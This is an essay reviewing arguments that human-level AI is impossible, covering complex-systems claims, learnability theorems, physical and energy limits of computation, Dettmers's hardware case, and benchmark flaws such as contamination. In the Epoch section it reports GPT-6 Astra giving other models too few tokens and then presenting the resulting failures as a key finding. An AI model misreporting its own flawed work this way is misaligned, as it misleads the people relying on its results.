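Landgrebe and Smith say in advance that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because these lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. They are right that a bet with fixed odds is much simpler than looking after small children in a playground. But with this answer, non-ergodicity alone is no longer enough to make a machine fail, so they also need the premise that real complex systems contain no patterns a program could use.

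That premise is hard to believe, because the weather has seasons and conversations have conventions. It would also be a problem for people, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that nobody can beat chance at predicting unseen cases that have no connection with the cases they have seen. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution has prepared human brains over hundreds of millions of years, and an adult also has decades of experience. If that preparation helps people in new situations, the future must resemble the past in some useful way, and a machine might learn the resemblance too.

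### What it takes to cope

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, separates two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. One, which he calls the coping argument, starts from the premise that people cope with some complex systems in their surroundings that can't be adequately modelled on a computer. If brains were computers, the argument goes, they could cope only by running adequate models of those systems, so brains aren't computers.

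In his review, Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. People facing a hurricane board up their windows or leave town without knowing exactly which houses it will hit, and their best help in deciding which to do is an imperfect computer model. If this counts as coping, then coping doesn't require an adequate model, and a machine might cope too. If coping requires the control that an adequate model would provide, then people don't cope with hurricanes either.

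Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never made this argument and agree that it is flawed. But they still contrast the brain, which can deal with non-ergodic processes, with mathematical models, which they say can't. They therefore need to explain why a machine couldn't manage with rough approximations, as people do.

Approximations can be very good even when we can't find exact solutions. There is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under mutual gravity, but in 2022 NASA steered its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid millions of miles away and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Simon cites the mission as a reason to doubt that good enough approximations are impossible in principle. He accepts that three-body systems lack some of the seven features, and that approximation tends to get harder as a system gets more chaotic and its statistics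 change more.

### Does matching a brain require modelling one?

Simon calls the other argument the emulation argument. The brain is a complex system, so nobody can model it adequately, and without an adequate model nobody can reproduce its intelligence in a computer. The argument depends on step 4 above, the claim that modelling the system behind human intelligence is the only way to engineer that intelligence.

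Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, attacks that step by distinguishing simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same internal steps. For example, two programs that alphabetize a list of names by different methods simulate each other but don't emulate each other. Rapaport argues that most AI researchers want the outputs and don't mind how a machine gets them. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

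Even the outputs needn't match those of any particular person. Simon compares predicting where an actual hurricane will come ashore with producing a realistic artificial one. The seven features may make the first task impossible, but forecasters can do the second, because an artificial hurricane only has to behave as hurricanes in general do. A model that predicts everything you will say next year is probably out of reach too, but a machine doesn't have to be a copy of you to have human-level intelligence, since other people aren't copies of you either.

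Someone might defend step 4 by arguing that computers can only run models, so an intelligent computer must be running a model of intelligence. This argument conflates two meanings of "model". Computers run only models in the sense that every program is a mathematical object, but that doesn't mean an intelligent program has to describe a brain. AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed the best Go players without any description of how their brains worked.

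Go programs, which Landgrebe and Smith fairly regard as narrow, still show that a machine can match people at something without modelling them. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of it, and farmers bred better wheat long before anyone knew about genes. Saba, though sympathetic to the book, similarly argues that people can build and use systems whose behaviour they can't model, such as programs that rewrite themselves as they run. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineering is different, because engineers need a model to make a device meet its requirements. Engineers do design bridges that way, but developers of neural networks test a trained system's behaviour without being able to derive it beforehand.

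Some philosophers accept step 4. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, endorses the impossibility argument and disputes only the book's title, because he thinks machines could dominate people's lives without general intelligence. He repeats Landgrebe and Smith's observation that nobody can model even the simplest living organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain molecule by molecule. But Fjelland gives no separate reason to think intelligence requires such a copy, and much of what organisms do, such as digesting food, has no obvious role in reasoning.

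In a more cautious version of the argument, a machine doesn't need to model a brain but must have the seven features itself. Simon doubts that this requirement excludes computers. A neural network's connection strengths change throughout training. Training is also non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of the possible settings and never visit the others. Language models handle words differently depending on context.

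### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

Step 2 also has problems. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, like that of solving the halting problem. Rapaport points out that Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution existed, and that Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof. Instead, they review known modelling methods and argue that each one fails. Rapaport calls this an epistemic "cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows how, and says it doesn't establish a logical one.

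Their book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of model but claims that leaders in the field, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out a big enough revolution. Neither physicist proved that such a revolution is impossible, and people living before calculus was invented could hardly have imagined calculus. Saba, who found much of the book convincing, had the same reservation and wrote that "never" is a very long time.

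The word "adequate" is also ambiguous. Rapaport took it to mean perfect and objected that people get by with imperfect knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never required perfection and that their claim applies to models at any level of exactness. But if an adequate model of the brain is just one good enough to produce intelligent behaviour, the premise that no computer can run an adequate model already contains the conclusion that no computer can behave intelligently, and it needs independent support. If "adequate" means accurate enough to predict what a particular brain will do, the premise is plausible, but a machine doesn't need such a model to behave intelligently.

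### Simulating a brain from the laws of physics

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He showed that an ordinary digital computer can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he wanted, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

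Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also say that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody could obtain these for the roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles of a brain and the surroundings that constantly affect it. They don't claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had this information.

This second answer is a convincing objection to copying a brain from physical measurements. But anyone who gives it concedes that a suitable program could exist. If one could, then being a computer doesn't prevent a machine from having human-level intelligence, and the dispute is about whether anyone can find such a program. Measuring every particle in a brain is one way to look for it. Training is another, and it doesn't require those measurements.

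Their third answer is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. The same is true of the person whose brain is simulated. Given the same signals from the world, the simulation would respond as that person would, mistakes included, and human-level intelligence requires no more than that.

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to people who cite the universal approximation theorems. These state that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems don't show that training will find the right connection strengths, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. So the theorems can't prove that human-level AI is possible. But a critic of an impossibility argument only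 needs to find a step that fails. Step 4 fails, so the argument doesn't prove that human-level AI is impossible. This leaves only the much narrower claim that nobody will make a computer model accurate enough to predict one particular person's life in detail, which may well be true.

### A limit on prediction that has a proof

There are real theorems about dynamical systems that machines can't learn. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, in *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*, proved several, and *Nature Communications* published their study in 2026 under a different title. They consider a system whose state $x$ changes at each step according to an unknown rule $F$:

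$$x_{n+1}=F(x_n).$$

The learner receives as many examples of a state and its successor as it wants. Its task is to work out the spectrum of the system's Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of the system change from one step to the next. Roughly, the spectrum is a list of numbers $\lambda$ for which some measurement $\varphi$ nearly follows the simple pattern

$$\varphi(x_n)=\lambda^n\varphi(x_0).$$

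Each of these numbers corresponds to a steady state, a regular oscillation, or a pattern that grows or dies away, so the spectrum is useful for forecasting.

For two broad classes of systems, Colbrook and colleagues proved that no algorithm converges on the right spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data. No randomised algorithm can guarantee a chance of success above 50 per cent. The proof works by constructing a system on which a given algorithm fails. Whenever the algorithm is about to settle on an answer, the proof alters the system in places the algorithm hasn't examined, so that the data so far still fit but the right answer is different. In one class, the algorithm can't tell when it has enough data, and in the other, it can't reliably distinguish temporary from lasting behaviour.

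The theorem doesn't identify a system on which every algorithm fails, and Colbrook and colleagues note that people can sometimes design an algorithm for a single known system.

The limit holds for any type of computer, including idealised ones that calculate with infinitely many digits, and equally for people. A scientist who has made finitely many observations has to give the same answer for two systems that agree on all of them, however insightful the scientist is. An argument that uses the theorem to separate people from machines would have to show that people have another source of information about the system and explain why a machine couldn't have it too.

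The study also shows how to avoid the limit. If the learner knows that the system preserves volume, as an ideal frictionless system does, and knows how far apart one step can move two nearby states, an algorithm can converge on the right answer and report how large its error could be. Without that knowledge, a learner can still succeed in stages, for example by first collecting more and more data and then considering more and more measurements, but no single rule determines when to move from one stage to the next.

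Colbrook and colleagues tested their methods on Arctic sea ice, using satellite records from 1979 to 2021. Sea ice is clearly part of a complex system, and its statistics are changing as the ice shrinks. For forecasts more than a month ahead, their method, which trained in under a second on a laptop, beat both IceNet, a neural network with 44 million adjustable weights, and a leading physical model from the European weather centre. They say that chaos in the atmosphere and errors in the measurements still limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. The example contradicts the claim that learning from past data must fail when the distribution changes, at least where the change follows a pattern.

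Chaos isn't always an obstacle to learning. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) reports that the behaviour of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from the study of air currents, is consistent with only one underlying model. For some non-chaotic systems, several models would produce identical behaviour, so no amount of observation could identify the right one. A learner might therefore discover a chaotic system's exact equations and still be unable to predict its distant future, because it can't measure the starting state exactly.

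In its summary of the sea-ice study, the University of Cambridge suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots start making false statements in long answers. This is an analogy, since the theorems are about learning a system's spectrum from data, not about whether a language model's statements are true.

### Unseen sequences, and crows

Landgrebe and Smith predict, among other things, that good tests will show machines failing "to cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens, and a model's training text contains perhaps $10^{13}$ tokens. Almost any original paragraph is therefore absent from the training text, yet language models usually cope with such paragraphs.

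They probably mean situations of an unfamiliar kind. As evidence they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to language models that write out their reasoning. One model nearly always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of river-crossing puzzles of that size. This fits the prediction, but the puzzles also differ in that a simple recipe solves the Tower of Hanoi, while crossing the river requires a search for moves that break no rules.

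Later models have done much better with unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra worked out the goals and rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions, and AI systems have proved previously unproved theorems. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules, so they are logic systems and don't test the argument. They ask for a test that uses non-ergodic data that developers hold back from training and constantly renew.

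Forecasting world events comes close to that description. Elections and wars arise from complex systems, and no model can have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons, language models had already passed the median member of the public but were still behind superforecasters. So the prediction also looks wrong on this reading, if coping means doing about as well as an ordinary person. A defender could set the standard at the level of the best forecasters and wait for further results, but most people would fail that standard too.

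Rapaport quotes another of the book's predictions, that machines "fail to reach the intelligence level of higher animals", and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine rivals even a crow. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows some food that was out of reach and some short pieces that fitted together. Without being shown how, four of the crows joined pieces into a tool long enough to get the food.

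The claim is true so far if it covers everything a crow does. No robot can live outdoors for years, finding its own energy and avoiding danger. But this is partly because of physical limits such as batteries and wings, and a person would also do badly at living like a crow. A fairer test of intelligence would use the problems that researchers set for animals. In 2019, Matthew Crosby and colleagues ran a competition in which programs controlled a simulated animal that had to find food in 900 tasks they hadn't seen before. The winner solved fewer than half. Those programs were tiny compared with the models of 2026, so their scores are little guide to what machines can do now. For problem-solving, the claim about crows is best treated as untested until someone gives the same new puzzles to real crows and current systems, with the machine in a body that can handle the puzzle pieces.

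## Limits set by physics

Every computer takes up space, uses energy and gives off heat, whatever program it runs. Physics therefore limits how much a machine of a given size and power can compute, and we can calculate those limits. To derive a ceiling on intelligence from one of them, someone also has to show that intelligence above a certain level needs more computation than physics allows.

### Erasing a bit

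In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a binary digit, or bit. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so some trace of the old value must survive. If the computer doesn't keep that trace, it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

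$$E=k_BT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B\approx1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per degree is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. In 2012 physicists in France and Germany measured the heat from erasing a single bit, and in 2016 another group flipped a magnetic bit for only 44 per cent more than the minimum.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible step, such as changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, has no minimum energy requirement, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps. A reversible computer would still have to erase bits to correct its errors, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* describes reversible computing as unlikely to work at the speeds of ordinary processors. We can assume, in the ceiling argument's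 favor, that machines never use reversible computing.

### Speed and distance

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's $E=mc^2$ with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about $1.4\times10^{50}$ bits a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd noted the criticism that such limits misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. He used a later theorem, by which a system with average energy $E$ needs at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ seconds to change into a distinguishable state ($\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant). A kilogram can therefore perform at most

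$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar}\approx5.4\times10^{50}$$

operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure.

A computer at this limit would have to convert all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compared the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. The supercomputer Frontier, which fills a hall, performs about $1.7\times10^{18}$ operations a second.

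The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. In a processor that ticks three billion times a second, a signal can travel at most 10 centimetres per tick. The brain's fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the same distance. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be that wide without having longer internal delays than a brain.

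### What 20 watts would pay for

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that would pay for

$$\frac{20}{2.9\times10^{-21}}\approx7\times10^{21}$$

erasures a second. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how often signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He multiplied $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second at each, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. The energy budget would therefore cover between 7 million and 700 million erasures for every signal.

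We can't conclude that the brain wastes nearly all its energy, because nobody knows how much computation goes with each signal. Carlsmith thought $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations a second would plausibly be enough to match what the brain does. Other estimates in his survey are much higher, up to $10^{43}$ for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. He also stressed that neuroscientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. They have known the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells since 1986, but when he wrote his report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

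Published comparisons with Landauer's limit vary enormously, and they count different things as information. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the minimum power for the brain's information processing at 2.37 watts and its actual power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, an efficiency of 79 per cent. This calculation counts every detail of the brain's voltage as information and treats each new pattern as erasing the previous one, which implies about $8\times10^{20}$ erasures a second. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements of blowfly vision that count only what the cells convey about the scene. In those measurements, one bit took about $5\times10^{-14}$ joules, or 17 million times the minimum.

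If the blowfly figure is a better guide, physics allows machines far more efficient than brains. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives tens of $k_BT$ per bit as an ambitious but realistic target for future electronics. At $40k_BT$ per bit, 20 watts would power about $10^{20}$ bit operations a second, which is still at least 100,000 for each signal in the brain.

If the brain really is 79 per cent efficient, no machine could do the same processing on much less power, but a machine could use more power. A 100-megawatt data centre draws five million times as much power as the brain. The limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Lloyd are "true but too weak to matter" as ceilings on machine intelligence.

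### Is there enough electricity?

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. The article calls such a machine impossible with present-day semiconductors but not in principle, so its argument applies only to that technology.

The Frontier supercomputer uses 21 megawatts, which works out to about $1.2\times10^{-11}$ joules per operation. The table shows how much power a computer would need to match various estimates of the brain's computation at that efficiency, and at Landauer's limit if each arithmetic operation erases 10,000 bits.

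| Operations a second | Source of the estimate | Power at Frontier's efficiency | Power at Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Carlsmith, low end | 125 watts | 0.3 milliwatts |
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 12 kilowatts | 0.03 watts |
| $10^{17}$ | Carlsmith, high end | 1.2 megawatts | 3 watts |
| $10^{21}$ | Tim Dettmers, 2015 | 12 gigawatts | 29 kilowatts |

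Even the last row needs only a dozen large nuclear reactors. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, which would power nearly $3\times10^{23}$ operations a second at Frontier's efficiency. The argument works only if a superintelligence would need more than that, which is almost 300 million times the $10^{15}$ operations a second that Carlsmith thought was probably enough for a human mind.

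A defender of the ceiling argument can object that training a system takes far more computation than running it. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, thirty years of experience takes about $10^{24}$ operations, which would use 3.5 gigawatt-hours on Frontier. If a machine needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, its training would use about 0.01 per cent of the world's yearly electricity. Training could use much more if the brain's computation is nearer the figure in the last row, but the objection would then depend on an estimate that few of Carlsmith's sources support.

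Energy use also matters less if the work is valuable. A commenter on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that a brain-sized model might run on a kilowatt if we knew the right algorithms. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 10 cents an hour, far below any wage in a rich country.

### Dettmers's argument from hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known recent argument of this kind in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He specialises in running large models on modest hardware. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls that his findings about low-precision numbers ended up in the design of Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA's GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI systems). His argument runs roughly as follows:

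- P1. Computers have to move data as well as do arithmetic, and as transistors shrink, moving data gets relatively more expensive.
- P2. GPUs stopped improving much in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from one-off features, such as storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits, and these have nearly run out.
- P3. Each equal step of progress takes a multiple of the resources that the previous step took.
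- P4. Further scaling will therefore become physically infeasible within a year or two.
- P5 (hidden). General AI needs more computation than machines will have by then.

The first premise has good support. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 65,000 times as much. Engineers reduce the energy spent on fetching by using data many times once they have fetched it. If a data centre handles a thousand users' requests together, it can fetch each connection strength once for all of them, and fetching then takes about 65 times as much energy per request as adding.

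The argument's weak point is its unstated premise about how much computation general AI needs. Dettmers gives no figure in the essay, though in 2015 he estimated $10^{21}$ operations a second for the brain by counting possible computations in the branches of nerve cells. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a discussion of his earlier case, objects that he assumed there are no computational shortcuts. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses a great many nerve signals, but a chip needs only one operation. An estimate of the computation needed to copy the brain's method can show how much would be enough, but it can't show the minimum a machine needs, which an argument for a ceiling requires.

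The essay also compares machines with brains in a way that undermines its conclusion. Dettmers writes that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. That may be true, but data centres don't get their energy from digestion. And if the physical nature of computation ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out ours. Dettmers had answered this point in an earlier online comment, arguing that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts because it would overheat. But that argument only applies to silicon in a small space, and engineers can spread a machine over several buildings.

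He also requires general AI to do physical work, and he doubts that household robots would be worth buying. But a robot could do the work well and still not be worth buying.

The next table separates the limits in this debate by where they come from.

| Limit | Follows from | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules to erase a bit at room temperature | Physics | Reversible steps avoid it |
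| 3.3 nanoseconds for a signal to travel a metre | Physics | Nothing, though denser machines have shorter distances |
| 1.3 nanojoules to fetch two numbers | Present chips | Memory closer to the arithmetic |
| Price of a GPU's computing power | Manufacturing cost | Cheaper production |
| Electricity available to a data centre | Energy supply | New power stations |

Dettmers's argument is rated "refuted" as a ceiling argument because the limits he relies on come mostly from the last three rows of the table, and he gives no minimum requirement for general AI. His hardware claims could still be right as forecasts.

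### Replies from hardware engineers

Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that rents out computing power for AI, answered that engineers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to his figures, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. He added that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they didn't yet reflect the newest chips.

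Low utilisation partly supports Dettmers, since arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. Even perfect utilisation would make training only five times more efficient. If each step of progress takes ten times the resources of the last, as his third premise might imply, a fivefold gain equals about 0.7 of a step. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the analyst Dylan Patel argues that designing models, software and chips together can yield a hundredfold gain, which would equal two steps. Neither reply shows that hardware can improve forever, but Dettmers would have to say how many steps remain.

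A commenter on the essay pointed out that it ignores analogue hardware such as memristors, which can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. The commenter thought this hardware promised to be orders of magnitude more efficient, but until someone builds a large system from it, this is only a reason to doubt that today's chips are as efficient as hardware can get.

Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling*. They still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents were already useful. Fu said that agents could help even with the difficult programs that control GPUs. Dettmers, who uses AI heavily, has disclosed that a model wrote more than 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, largely from his dictation.

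### The forecasts after a year

Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked around 2018 looks wrong even for the years before he wrote. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, performed about $10^{14}$ operations a second and cost about $10,000, according to the Open Philanthropy report. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about $2.25\times10^{15}$ at the same 16-bit precision, and NVIDIA's chief executive put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. That is roughly six times as many operations per dollar, without counting the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. However, this comparison uses peak speeds, so it overstates the improvement if the newer chip spends more of its time waiting for data from memory.

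He expected improvements from linking chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. The latest racks were a large improvement. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives 14 to 20 terabytes of memory for NVIDIA's 72-chip systems, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 for the older eight-chip servers, and predicts that OpenAI will have enough of the new racks only in mid to late 2026. This supports Fu's point that models lag behind hardware, but doesn't show whether another improvement of that size will follow.

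For some uses, the GPU may not be the right machine to measure. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and other leading laboratories were evaluating systems from Cerebras and NVIDIA's Groq line, which produce answers faster than ordinary GPUs but handle fewer requests at once.

The essay suggested that progress in AI might already be levelling off, but it continued in 2026. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and ARC Prize recorded near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from larger computers and how much from better methods, so they count against the expected plateau more than against his view of chips. His forecast that scaling had one or two years left runs until December 2027. A fair test would compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation,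 and check whether the extra computation still improves them enough to justify its cost.

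## How verdicts on these arguments go wrong

People can follow all seven steps of the test and still reach the wrong verdict, usually because they misread a machine's success or failure. People made a similar mistake in Berlin in the early 1900s about a horse called Clever Hans, who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when his owner knew the answer and 6 per cent when his owner didn't. Questioners unintentionally relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans took this as a cue to stop. Melanie Mitchell uses Hans as a cautionary tale for AI research in her interview with Quanta Magazine.

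Pfungst tested whether the horse was doing arithmetic by changing the one other thing that could explain its success. The same method works for both the successes and the failures of AI.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code, then writes a repair, which hidden tests check. Developers widely used the benchmark to show how well their models could program, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

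OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests were so narrow that they rejected working repairs, and others checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't give that name, so any solution that used a different one failed.

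The other problem was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. The Google model could do this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems, or 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

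Contamination inflates models' scores, while tests that reject correct repairs lower them. The engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent they found faulty is a share of those problems, not of the whole benchmark. They found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody can solve those without having seen the answers, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent.

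The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months. A defender of a ceiling argument could have taken this slow progress as a sign that models were reaching their limit, when the benchmark itself limited how high they could score. So a faulty benchmark can lead people to declare a ceiling argument confirmed or refuted too soon.

The best check for contamination is to give the model new tasks of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built from material from the previous three months, because the model might have seen anything older. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar check by the research group Epoch AI using Slay the Spire, a nearly ten-year-old strategy video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its games at the basic difficulty and 17 per cent at the hardest. It won 35 per cent at the hardest difficulty of the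 sequel, which came out this year. This doesn't show that the model plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier than the original's. The best human players win about 95 per cent of games there, compared with about 85 per cent in the original. But the model's results on such a new game do suggest that memory wasn't the main reason for its success.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against benchmarks

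Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can adequately model the complex system behind human intelligence, used OpenAI's audit in October 2026 to answer critics who point to rising scores. They added several other findings:

- The leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith note that the newer benchmark's tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.
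- Some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before.
- Language models that mark other models' answers tend to prefer longer ones.
- Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result.

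Publishing only the best result can raise a score without any improvement in the model. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see all these problems as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

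They concede that none of this proves their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A faulty benchmark shows only that this benchmark can't establish what a model can do. They also accept that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination.

Their criticism is fair for many scores, but it doesn't apply to computer-checked proofs of open problems. An open problem has no published answer to leak, and Lean checks each step whatever the proof's style or length. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about the quantum theory of forces, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. A sceptic could object that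 OpenAI chose its own examiners. That matters for whether the formal statement is the right one, but it doesn't affect the computer's check of the steps.

The proofs don't test Landgrebe and Smith's own claim, though, which concerns environments without fixed rules.

### One success and reliable ability

A single computer-checked proof is enough to refute the claim that no machine will ever prove an open conjecture. It isn't enough to refute the claim that no machine will do a job reliably. If a system succeeds in all of $n$ independent attempts at similar tasks, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is at least

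$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

After one success and no failures, the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate is 5 per cent. Ten successes without a failure raise the bound to 74 per cent, and 59 raise it to 95 per cent.

Before Claude Fable 5.2 launched publicly, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked it for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged the video it made in one attempt to be roughly at the level of a human expert. But he also wrote that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Someone who saw only the video would miss these gaps, which Mollick says are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

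Epoch AI has measured such gaps by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt without help. Epoch's staff marked the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

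In one of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader who checked only whether the model had run an experiment and written it up might have missed the mistake.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two models with similar overall benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a particular job.

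The reason may be that benchmark tasks are usually neater than real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of realistic office tasks and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Epoch's results don't confirm a ceiling either. The October study left out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably in one attempt most of the time. If researchers drop each task that machines master, the remaining tasks will always be ones that machines fail. Epoch also judges machines against the work of its own specialists, a standard that many people would fail too.

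### The Illusion of Thinking

Many people took *The Illusion of Thinking*, the June 2025 puzzle study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, as evidence that language models can't really reason. Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, used puzzles instead of standard benchmarks, partly to reduce contamination. They could also make a puzzle harder one step at a time and check every move with a simulator. There were four puzzles:

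- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides.
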